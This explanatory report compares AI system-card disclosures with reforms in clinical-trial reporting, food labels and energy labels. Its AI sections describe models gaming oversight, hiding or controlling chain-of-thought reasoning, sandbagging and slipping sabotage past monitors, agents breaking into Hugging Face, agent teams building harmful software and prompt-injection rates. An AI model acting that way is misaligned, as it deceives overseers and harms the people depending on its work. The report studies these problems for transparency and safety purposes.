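The Astra card covers the subject under "metagaming", which OpenAI defines as reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, rather than only about the task. "Oversight gaming" is the special case where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. A model that writes "this looks like a test" and then does the job as usual is metagaming. If it avoids a forbidden shortcut only because it expects a grader to check, it is also gaming oversight.

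OpenAI revised this section six days after publishing the card to stress that it was measuring only what the model had written down. It removed a comparison chart that might have confused readers and added examples of both behaviours. It also warned that observing no failures did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings.

At least one company's cards cover evaluation awareness, but the rates are hard to compare between companies. A high rate may be due as much to artificial-looking tests as to the model's skill at recognising them. A rate may fall because the company made its tests more realistic or because the model stopped mentioning its suspicions.

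### Written reasoning as a means of oversight

Before it acts, a reasoning model usually writes out its thinking in a text called a chain of thought. A monitor, often another AI model, can read this text and look for signs of trouble. OpenAI has said that such a monitor would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face if it had been running at the time, as Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, point out. They argue that this kind of oversight depends on five conditions:

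1. The model writes its reasoning down, and needs to do so for complex problems.
2. The text is in language that people can read.
3. The text reflects the computation that the model actually performed.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour.
5. Reading the text helps the monitor more than watching the model's actions alone.

The third condition, called faithfulness, can fail in three ways, and no single test detects all of them. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification. Testers can look for this by planting a cue that influences the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. The model may also need to write out text to reach its answer, even though the words don't describe its computation. To detect this, testers alter the text and check whether the answers get worse, as they should if the words describe the computation. Finally, the model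 may hide information in its choice of words, in which case rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning should make its answers worse.

Evidence on these conditions has quickly become less reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought. This was good news because a model that cannot control its reasoning will struggle to disguise it. By September, OpenAI had found that Astra controlled its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without detection and sometimes got sabotage past them. OpenAI saw no evidence of hidden codes. In most of these tests, OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, so the results are better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it tends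 to do.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looked for the causes by studying two rough proxies for monitorability: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. The researchers found that models reason better without writing when initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both proxies imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as companies make them more intelligent.

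The earlier OpenAI work complicates this a little, because control fell quickly in its tests with more post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. The effect presumably depends on the kind of training, so a general trend is a poor substitute for results on the particular model a customer is using. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute point in the same direction as OpenAI's latest findings. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

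Davies and Bearman examined disclosures by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI up to mid-October 2026. They gave all three full marks for reporting how much access to a model's reasoning helps a monitor, and partial marks on the other four conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI test faithfulness in different ways, while Google DeepMind does not report it systematically in its safety framework reports. None of the three publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.

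Even where all three companies publish results, readers can't easily compare them. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning was "substantially higher" than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found a slight increase from Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Mythos 5.1, using the most effective prompt. Google found that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control than Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. Each company compared its new model with its own older ones, so readers can follow the trend within a company but can't tell which new model is best at disguising its reasoning.

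Customers can't check much of this either. *Beyond Training* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI showed customers only summaries of the reasoning, and that Anthropic left it out by default for its Fable and Mythos models. The companies have some good reasons for this. Competitors could train models on the raw reasoning, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer omits. Davies and Bearman therefore want companies to give qualified outsiders the raw reasoning and the relevant facts about a model's architecture. Several developers have already shared raw reasoning with METR on agreed terms.

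draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, proposes a disclosure that would not require anyone to hand over the text. Every frontier developer would publish how its models' skill at predicting text relates to the length of task they can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. This would fit in a card as a single chart.

A decline in monitorability also affects how to read the rest of a card. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that key evidence for Astra's good behaviour in its system card comes from monitoring its chain of thought. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, for instance, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the monitor caught 80 of 100 cases of misbehaviour by Sol but only 40 of 80 by Astra, because Astra wrote less about its misbehaviour, flags would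 fall by 50 per cent but actual misbehaviour by only 20 per cent.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anything like this happened, and Astra's better results may well be real. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, though, treats some of the improved behaviour as a possible warning sign. Either way, someone who reads each section of the card separately could easily miss the connection.

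### Well-behaved agents in careless teams

Developers mostly test a model as a single agent, but customers increasingly use several copies together, with one dividing up the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested five Anthropic models to see whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team. In each team, one copy acted as project manager and split a programming task among eight others, which could not message each other directly.

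One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, sending a patient home cost $500, and 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis. To catch 95 per cent of them, a program had to treat at least 27 patients. Even with no false alarms, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the cost limit.

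Teams tended to make worse choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, or 16 to 17 more missed cases among 28 sepsis patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

More capable models did not make worse teams on a second task, in which the agents had to build a program that recommends news articles. The most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A customer could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the single agent's results, or even from the same team's results on another task.

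Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients and to try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than ordinary teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

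Of the remedies tested, having agents review each other's work and giving them a group chat did not reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of the whole program's safety raised the average score on the sepsis task by 26 points over the ordinary team, and a written safety specification raised it by 15. Combining the two raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy in both programming tasks, although Opus 4.6 still scored 8 points below the single agent on the news task. In ten further tasks, where agents wrote consulting proposals, a similar combination worked best for Opus 4.1.

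Diffusion of responsibility is a plausible explanation for the gap, but it is less certain than the gap itself. It consistently accounted for the news results only with Opus 4.7. A Claude model judged the agents' actions knowing how each run had ended, which might have biased it even though it had to support its answers with quotations. The study covered only Claude models, and two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The tasks also forced a choice between safety and business goals, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work.

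OpenAI's Astra card has a section on unintended communication between agents, but the problems in this study arose while the agents were working together as the researchers had arranged. To cover such teams, a card would have to describe how many agents there were, how they divided the work and whether any of them was responsible for all of it. A developer can't test every team its customers might build, but it could test one or two standard teams alongside the single agent and report both results.

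### Tools, permissions, filters and logs

An agent's tools determine what it can reach, such as a web browser or a company's email. Permissions determine what it may do there without asking for approval. Filters block some requests or answers, and logs let people reconstruct what happened. Two products built on the same model can differ in all four.

An agent's permissions affect how much damage prompt injection can do. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or message. On one set of these attacks, OpenAI raised the average success rate of its models' defences from 96.23 per cent to 99.79 per cent, which would reduce successful attacks from about 38 per thousand to 2. Two successes may hardly matter if the agent can only read a calendar, but an agent that can make payments could lose a great deal of money. Customers often choose these settings, so the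 rate a developer measures doesn't show how much damage a successful attack would do.

The AI Agent Index surveys how companies document whole agents. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer, first author on the audit card proposal, led its latest update, which covers 30 widely used products and draws on public information and correspondence with developers. Only four of the products have their own system card, 25 have no disclosed results from internal safety tests, and 23 have had no third-party testing. Nine have published capability scores, often without corresponding safety results.

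The gaps are mostly about safety. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries (56 per cent), compared with 17 per cent of all 1,350 entries. Nearly all the agents depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the agents' developers may assume that the model's card is enough. But the model's developer usually can't know which tools another company will add or how long that company will keep its logs.

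The index covers the market in 2025, and some of these products probably have better documentation now. Counting them is difficult because a product's safety documentation can be inside the card for the model it runs on. For example, on 29 September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. A customer looking for safety documentation on dots has to know to check that card.

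The same card describes several other parts of the system. OpenAI monitors Astra for misalignment whenever the model uses tools, for both outside customers and its own staff. Inside the company, the monitoring system can alert people who have the power to stop the work, and a new model must pass alignment tests before employees can use it. However, OpenAI ran the card's main tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) on the model alone, so those scores don't show how much the product's extra layers of protection help.

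### How far the cards have stretched

Developers have not been confined to the nine original headings. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude 4 gave 29 of about 120 pages to an alignment assessment, which covers the model's tendencies, a subject that hardly arose for a smile detector. OpenAI's section on metagaming is newer still, and the company renamed and rewrote it within a week.

The table covers three documents from autumn 2026: OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. It separates information that is hard to compare from information that is missing.

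| Property | Examples of what companies report | Why it is hard to compare | What is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | Astra's written reasoning about graders and monitors | Rates depend on how realistic the tests are | Any suspicion the model did not write down |
| Written reasoning | Readability, detection and value to a monitor, for all three | Companies use different tests and definitions | A full set of faithfulness tests, from all three |
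| Several agents | Unintended communication between agents, for Astra | Results depend on the team's structure and task | How a customer's own team would behave |
| Non-model parts | Monitoring for Astra; different safeguards for Fable and Mythos | Companies describe different layers of protection | The tools, permissions and logs a customer adds |

Developers could not fill in much of the right-hand column on their own, whatever template they used. Only customers know what an agent can access within their business, and nobody can yet count a model's unstated suspicions. Faithfulness is the exception because suitable tests exist, and a company could add them to its next card without waiting for its competitors.

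Comparability is harder because it requires companies to agree. Davies and Bearman recommend what companies should report but mostly let them choose the tests, partly so that they can adopt better methods as these appear and partly because a fixed test would give developers a reason to train for a good score. They make a partial exception for detection, where they want a shared set of threats. This seems a reasonable compromise, although it means many results will remain comparable only within one company. A single compulsory test would solve that problem for a while, but it could become as misleading as SWE-bench Verified once models had learned to pass it.

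## How medicine changed the reporting of clinical trials

Medical researchers also inherited a format, the journal article, and have spent three decades trying to fix what it leaves out. The most important articles report randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo. By the 1990s these articles had a standard structure of introduction, methods, results and discussion. They usually reported how much a treatment had helped patients, but were much less reliable about its harms, how the researchers had run the trial, and whether they had changed the plan along the way.

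### What trial articles left out

Trial reports often gave harms very little space. *Abstracts in high profile journals often fail to report harm* found that only 37 per cent of 363 trial abstracts mentioned harm. *An evaluation of the completeness of safety reporting* found that 69 per cent of 205 complementary medicine trials devoted more words to the authors' affiliations than to safety. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that published reports of psychiatric drug trials omitted more than half of the deaths and suicides.

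Many articles also did not report whether the staff enrolling patients could have known who would get which treatment. A doctor who knows that the next patient will get the placebo might put off enrolling someone very ill, and the two groups would then differ from the start. Hiding the assignments until patients have enrolled, which researchers call allocation concealment, prevents this. If an article doesn't mention allocation concealment, readers can't tell whether the researchers used it.

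Changed outcomes are harder to spot. A trial measures many outcomes, and researchers should choose the main one, called the primary outcome, before they start. Suppose a drug that doesn't work is tested on 14 independent outcomes. By the usual statistical standard, each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to show a real effect, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 per cent. Outcomes in actual trials overlap, which lowers the figure somewhat. Researchers who present an outcome that appeared to improve by chance as the primary one can make the drug look effective without inventing any data.

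This kind of switching was common. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2015 review of 27 studies that compared planned outcomes with published ones. In the median study, 31 per cent of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome.

### A checklist for trial reports

In 1996 an international group of trial researchers, statisticians and journal editors published the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, or CONSORT. It has a checklist of what a trial report must state and a diagram showing how many patients entered the trial, received each treatment, dropped out and were included in the analysis. Suppose 60 patients start a treatment, 10 drop out and 40 of the rest recover. The researchers could report a recovery rate of 80 per cent among those who finished or 67 per cent among those who started, and readers can see from the diagram which figure they have.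 As with STREAM, a badly designed study can still comply if the report describes it fully.

The group revised CONSORT in 2001, 2010 and 2025. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group made the latest version. They collected published criticisms of the old checklist and asked 317 people to rate each proposed change on a five-point scale. Of these, 198 were statisticians or other specialists in research methods and only 17 were patient representatives. After two more rounds of rating, 30 experts discussed the results at a two-day meeting. The new checklist has 30 items, including new ones on data sharing, the authors' conflicts of interest and how the researchers assessed harms.

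This is a careful but slow way to keep a format current. The work began in early 2020 and took more than five years. A company could publish some 30 system cards in that time at OpenAI's recent rate of about one every two months.

The best evidence that CONSORT helps comes from comparing journals. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than other journals on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, although only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest of those five concerned allocation concealment, which trials in endorsing journals described adequately 81 per cent more often. If 30 per cent of trials in other journals did so, for example, the figure for endorsing journals would be about 54 per cent,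 and nearly half of their trials would still lack an adequate description.

The comparison can't prove that CONSORT caused the improvement, as Hopewell and colleagues accept. Journals chose whether to endorse it, and careful editors may be more likely both to endorse a checklist and to publish good reports. Three of the five reviewers also led the CONSORT group.

Endorsing CONSORT could also require very little of a journal. According to *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, more than 600 journals endorsed it, typically with a sentence in their instructions to authors. Turner and colleagues counted a journal as an endorser even if it only recommended the checklist, and they couldn't determine whether editors checked that authors had followed it.

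Trials of COVID-19 treatments offer a rough test of how much journals improved reporting. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* compared 121 journal articles with 130 preprints, which researchers post online before a journal accepts them. Only 35 per cent of the articles fully reported the planned primary outcome, compared with 30 per cent of the preprints, a difference that could be due to chance. Articles and preprints described equally well how patients were randomised. Peer review seems to have done little to make these reports more complete, though editors were working in a hurry and some of the journals may not have endorsed CONSORT.

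### Twenty-one years to add harms

The first versions of CONSORT, like the older trial articles, gave little attention to harms. Only one of the 22 items on the 2001 checklist concerned them. In 2004 the group published a separate extension with ten recommendations for reporting harms. It recommended, for instance, that researchers define each kind of adverse event and explain how they collected the information, since asking patients about particular symptoms can give a different total from waiting for patients to mention them.

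Few researchers followed the extension. *Reporting of harms data in RCTs* (Hodkinson et al., 2013) reviewed seven studies that had checked almost 800 trials against it. The share of trials that adequately defined their adverse events ranged from 0 to 59 per cent across the studies. Junqueira and colleagues later looked at 13 reviews of 522 trials, in which compliance with individual items ranged from 9 to 69 per cent. Reporting had improved only slightly since 2004.

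One likely reason is that the extension was a separate document. Important journals didn't mention it in their instructions, so an author could complete the main checklist without opening the extension. Some of its recommendations also combined several requirements. One listed five facts to report about how the researchers had collected their information, and an author who reported two of them might have considered the item done.

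When Junqueira and colleagues were updating the extension, 67 per cent of the people they surveyed wanted to merge it into the main checklist. Others worried that the result would be too long, so the team drafted a merged version and showed it to them. Most of the existing items needed only a few extra words, such as "outcomes of benefits and harms" in place of "outcomes". The final version changed 13 items and added three. CONSORT 2025 then included several harms items, 21 years after the extension first appeared.

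The team also advised authors to stop calling a treatment "safe", because readers may think this means the treatment causes no harm. Patient representatives objected to the term "side effect" because they thought it made harms sound less serious.

It is too early to judge the merged checklist, and the evidence from narrower fields is mixed. *Reporting of side-effects in clinical trials of psilocybin-assisted psychotherapy for psychiatric conditions* found that 24 trials met a median of 50 per cent of the 2004 recommendations and that reporting seemed to be improving. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* found that only 14 of 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery fully defined their outcomes for both benefits and harms.

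The extension's history is a reason to add to existing documents rather than create separate ones. Staufer and colleagues suggested that an audit card could be a section of a system card, and judging by medicine's experience, more developers would probably fill it in there than in a separate document.

### A record made before the results

An author can complete every checklist item for the outcomes in the article without mentioning that others were dropped or replaced. Readers would need a record from before the trial to notice the switch. A checklist also does nothing about trials that are never published.

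Two scandals drew attention to missing trial results. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) reports that GlaxoSmithKline settled a lawsuit in 2004 over suppressed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Critics then accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding evidence that a group of painkillers, including Merck's Vioxx, raised the risk of heart disease.

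Public registries already existed, but compliance was patchy. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors changed this in 2005, when its member journals began refusing to publish unregistered trials. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* explains that researchers had to register a trial before enrolling the first patient. The registry entry is dated and lists the planned outcomes, so anyone can later compare it with the published article.

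Goldacre and colleagues call the journals' decision the key driver of greater registration. The decision probably also solved a coordination problem. A single journal that turned away unregistered trials would have risked losing important papers to its competitors. When several leading journals adopted the rule together, researchers who wanted to publish in them could not easily avoid registering their trials.

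The rule still left gaps. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* traced 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, about a decade after the rule began. Researchers had registered only 64 per cent of them in advance. Within five years of completion, 81 per cent had reported results somewhere. The editors had no power over the rest, because they could enforce the rule only by refusing papers submitted to them.

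### Results required by law

The US Congress dealt with unpublished trials more directly. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many trials of approved drugs and devices to post their results on the government website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion, whether or not they publish an article. Sponsors must fill in tables describing the patients and giving each group's result for every primary and secondary outcome.

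These tables contain much that articles omit. In *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2013), Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues found no article for half of a random sample of drug trials with posted results. For 202 trials with both posted results and an article, the website gave complete figures for serious adverse events in 99 per cent of cases and the articles in 63 per cent.

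The difference in some trials was large. *Comparison of serious adverse events posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, which also examined 202 trials, found 30 whose articles didn't mention serious adverse events or reported that there were none. The sponsors of 12 of these trials had posted more than 10 such events on ClinicalTrials.gov, and the sponsors of six had posted more than 100.

The website's form also leaves things out. Only 1 per cent of the records that Riveros and colleagues examined gave the number of people assessed for eligibility, compared with 65 per cent of the articles, probably because the CONSORT diagram has a box for this number and the website's form does not. The same researchers evidently reported different facts about the same trial depending on which form they used.

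Sponsors now report results more quickly. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* found that, among 12,240 cancer trials, the share with results online or in a journal within two years rose from 5.1 per cent of those completed by 2007 to 39.1 per cent of those completed in 2017. The law and the journals' registration rule both came in around the start of that period, so the increase can't show how much each contributed.

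Enforcement has been weak. In March 2026 the FDA, the US drug regulator, reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing results. According to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), the reminders concerned over 3,000 trials, and nearly 30 per cent of the studies that the law very probably covered had no public results. The agency can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a trial one year late. RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* reported in April that the agency had imposed no fines in five years. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reports that the FDA has since sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma.

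The agency also doesn't publish a running count of who complies, so the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford does. Its tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists overdue trials and ranks their sponsors. Ben Goldacre, a doctor who campaigns for trial transparency, had argued for this kind of audit in *How to Get All Trials Reported* (2015), when the World Health Organization called on all researchers to report their trials.

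Many trials also fall outside the law. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that 1,468 finished trials on the American website had no posted results in October 2020. By the researchers' count, the law applied to only four of them. The true number is probably higher, because a US court had just extended the law to older trials that the count left out.

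### COMPare checks five leading journals

By 2015 medicine had a checklist, a registration rule and a law, and Goldacre and colleagues checked whether anyone used them to catch switched outcomes. They examined all 67 trials published over six weeks in five famous journals, all on CONSORT's public list of endorsers. For each trial, they looked for a protocol (the detailed plan) dated before the trial began, or a registry entry if they couldn't find one. They then searched the article for every planned outcome and any new ones. CONSORT allows researchers to change outcomes if they declare the change, so the team counted declared changes as correct.

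Fifty-eight of the 67 trials had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The articles correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones, and they added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without mentioning that these were new. The team wrote to the journal about each of the 58 trials, with these results:

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correct | Secondary outcomes correct | Letters published |
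|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 31% | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 72% | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 70% | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 65% | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 47% | 0 of 20 |

The *BMJ* published its letters only as online comments, and *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print a letter, though it gave readers only two weeks to write in. The *BMJ* formally corrected one trial, and no other journal corrected any trial's outcomes.

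The editors' replies are the most useful part of the study. The *New England Journal* wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", and that it lacked the space to report every planned outcome, though its articles included 63 new outcomes without declaring them as new. It also thought interested readers could compare an article with the registry themselves, which took the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* considered registry errors the responsibility of the people who ran the registry. Editors at *Annals* thought COMPare treated any change of plan as bad science, but this misread both COMPare and CONSORT.

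Even within this small group, a journal's endorsement of CONSORT was a poor guide to its practice. The *New England Journal* denied requiring CONSORT and rejected every letter, yet it had by far the best record on primary outcomes. For 19 of its 22 trials, it also published a protocol written before the trial began, so readers could check the reported outcomes against it. *Annals* said it relied on protocols more than registries, but the team found no public pre-trial protocol for any of its five trials. In April 2016 *Annals* began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, a change it told journalists it had already planned.

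The study has limits. It covered only six weeks, some journals contributed only a few trials, and two of the researchers had worked with the *BMJ* on a transparency campaign. But the team put its coding of every outcome online, where editors and trial researchers had good reason to look for mistakes, and it learned of only two errors among 756 discrepancies. The team suggested that CONSORT divide its list of journals into those that "endorse" the checklist and those that "enforce" it.

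### TRIPOD and its revision for AI

Medicine also has a checklist for prediction models, which doctors use to estimate, for example, a patient's chance of having a disease or developing one later. According to *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*, published descriptions of these models often lacked the details needed to judge them, and in 2015 researchers produced a 22-item checklist called TRIPOD. Mitchell and colleagues cited TRIPOD as similar to their model card.

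Most prediction models at the time used regression, which combines a patient's risk factors in a formula. As machine learning spread, the old checklist fitted less well, and authors didn't follow it closely anyway. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* checked machine learning models in cancer care against TRIPOD and found the reporting poor. In April 2024, Collins, Moons and colleagues published *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a new version covering both regression and machine learning. Gary Collins and Karel Moons had also helped write the original.

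TRIPOD therefore had a group to maintain it, which replaced it after nine years because the technology had changed. The model card has had no such group. Hugging Face revised its own template in 2022, but that gave other companies no reason to change their system cards. A maintaining group can't make authors comply, as the cancer studies show, but it can at least decide which version of the list they should follow.

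### Which parts AI documentation has

Medicine's corrections combined four parts, and AI documentation has some version of most of them:

| Part | Medical example | Main weakness in medicine | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert list | CONSORT, TRIPOD | Authors could ignore it | STREAM |
| Gatekeeper who can refuse publication | Journals that rejected unregistered trials | The same journals rarely enforced CONSORT | None for system cards, which companies publish themselves |
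| Record made before the results | Trial registries | Few people compared it with the article | Risk thresholds in companies' safety frameworks |
| Outside checking | COMPare, the Oxford tracker | Slow, with no power to correct anything | Transparency indexes |

The registration rule required a record in advance and had editors to enforce it, and it changed researchers' behaviour more visibly than CONSORT did. Editors could also apply it in a minute by looking for a registration number. Checking outcomes takes hours, which may be why editors who agreed to check for registration resisted doing it.

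Lock-in explains only part of this history. The registration rule probably depended on journals acting together, but any of the five journals could have enforced CONSORT's standards for outcome reporting on its own. Their editors wanted to decide for themselves what to print, which is closer to the discretion that AI developers have kept over their cards.

AI developers could most easily borrow the advance record. They often publish the thresholds that would make them add safeguards, but outsiders rarely know which tests a company planned to run on a particular model. A developer could deposit that list with an outside body before testing began, along with the number of attempts for each test and the score that would delay the release. Someone could then notice if a planned test was missing from the system card. Companies often have to replace a test halfway through, but trial researchers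 have the same problem, and CONSORT lets them change an outcome as long as they report the change and give the reason.

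## How product labels, chemical safety sheets and audit reports were revised

Medical journals could make researchers register their trials by refusing papers from those who had not. Makers of food, appliances and chemicals do not depend on a similar gatekeeper, and companies pay their own auditors, so regulators had to revise the formats in these fields. They added a compulsory line to food labels, gave appliance labels a scale that can be reset, fixed the order of sections in chemical safety sheets, and required audit reports to include a statement written specifically about each company's accounts.

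### Trans fat on the Nutrition Facts panel

In 1993, the FDA issued rules requiring manufacturers to list total fat and saturated fat per serving on the Nutrition Facts panel, the table of nutrients on American packaged food. The panel had no line for trans fat, most of which came from vegetable oil partly hardened with hydrogen. The FDA's *Food Labeling* (2003) explains that the agency had thought a line premature because scientists did not yet agree on how trans fat affected health, but had warned that it might need to revisit the question.

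Food labels could mislead even careful shoppers. A spread might have 11 grams of fat per serving, of which 2 were saturated, 4 monounsaturated, 3 polyunsaturated and 2 trans. The manufacturer had to list only the total and the saturated fat, so the spread looked as healthy as one with the same two figures and no trans fat. If the manufacturer advertised the spread's fatty acids or cholesterol, it also had to list the monounsaturated and polyunsaturated fat. A shopper could then subtract the listed fats from the total and find 2 grams unaccounted for, but few shoppers do this.

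In February 1994 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, asked the FDA to change the panel, citing growing evidence that trans fat raises blood cholesterol and the risk of heart disease. The group first wanted manufacturers to count trans fat as saturated fat, then suggested printing the sum of the two. In 1999 the FDA proposed a combined figure with a footnote giving the amount of trans fat, and received more than 1,650 letters. Two years later the White House budget office asked the agency to consider giving the matter higher priority. The final rule of July 2003 put trans fat on its own line, directly below saturated fat, because the FDA wanted shoppers to understand that the two were chemically different. Manufacturers had until January 2006 to comply, almost twelve years after the petition.

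The new trans fat line gave only the amount in grams, while the saturated fat line also gave a percentage of the recommended daily limit. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, had recommended eating as little trans fat as possible but had not set a reference amount, so the FDA could not calculate a percentage. The FDA also dropped a proposed footnote advising people to keep their intake "as low as possible". A shopper could see that one biscuit had 2 grams and another had 1, but couldn't tell from the panel whether 2 grams was a lot.

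Manufacturers round any amount of trans fat below half a gram per serving down to zero, so someone who eats four servings with 0.4 grams each consumes 1.6 grams from a package labelled "0 g".

When it announced the rule, the FDA predicted that within three years of the deadline the new trans fat line would prevent 600 to 1,200 cases of heart disease and 250 to 500 deaths a year. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later found 58 per cent less trans fat in blood samples from white American adults in 2009 than in 2000. The label was not the only cause of this drop, since New York and other places restricted trans fat in restaurants during the same period, and the publicity had probably led some people to avoid it.

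Manufacturers seem to have responded to food labels more strongly than shoppers. Siyi Shangguan and colleagues pooled 60 studies from several countries and found that labels reduced people's total fat intake by about 11 per cent, while manufacturers cut the trans fat in their products by about 64 per cent. The trans fat figure rests on only three studies, but it makes sense because a manufacturer that dislikes the number on its package can change the recipe once, while a shopper has to read the label every time. In 2015 the FDA went further and decided that partly hydrogenated oils, the main source of trans fat, were no longer generally recognised as safe to add to food.

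### Added sugars

The same panel had a similar gap for sugar because it listed all sugars together. A shopper who saw 20 grams on a pot of strawberry yogurt could not tell how much came from the milk and fruit and how much the manufacturer had added. The FDA's *Food Labeling* (2016) revised the panel to reflect newer evidence on diet and chronic disease.

Covington's *FDA Issues Final Rules on Changes to Nutrition Labels* (2016) explains that manufacturers must now print "total sugars" and, on an indented line below, the grams of added sugars. The FDA also set a daily reference amount of 50 grams for added sugars. If a pot of yogurt contains 20 grams of sugar and 12 of them are added, the panel shows 12 grams and 24 per cent, so a shopper can see that one pot uses about a quarter of the daily amount.

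According to FDA slides, the agency proposed revisions to the Nutrition and Supplement Facts labels in March 2014 and July 2015 and finished the rules in May 2016. *FDA Announces Final Regulations on Nutrition and Supplement Facts Labels* (van Laack, 2016) gives the original compliance deadlines as July 2018 for most manufacturers and July 2019 for those with less than $10 million in annual food sales. The FDA (2018) extended these deadlines to January 2020 and January 2021. The deadline for most manufacturers therefore fell almost six years after the first proposal.

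The effect of this line is harder to isolate. Companies switched labels at different times between 2016 and 2021, and the pandemic abruptly changed what people bought during that period. Manufacturers also have a harder time removing sugar without customers noticing than replacing one frying oil with another, so the success with trans fat may not be a good guide.

### Energy labels with too many A grades

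The European energy label, introduced in the 1990s, grades appliances by efficiency on a coloured scale from A to G. Manufacturers improved their products, partly to get better grades, and the top class filled up. European legislators responded by adding A+, A++ and eventually A+++ above the old A.

The extra classes kept the label useful to engineers but confused shoppers. From 2012, efficiency rules kept most new refrigerators below A+ off the market, so a refrigerator with the excellent-sounding grade of A+ was among the least efficient on sale. The top class also differed between products, so someone who had bought an A+++ washing machine might wrongly assume that a better class existed for another appliance whose scale stopped at A. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017) acknowledged both problems. Developers have the same trouble with a benchmark on which every leading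 model scores above 90 per cent.

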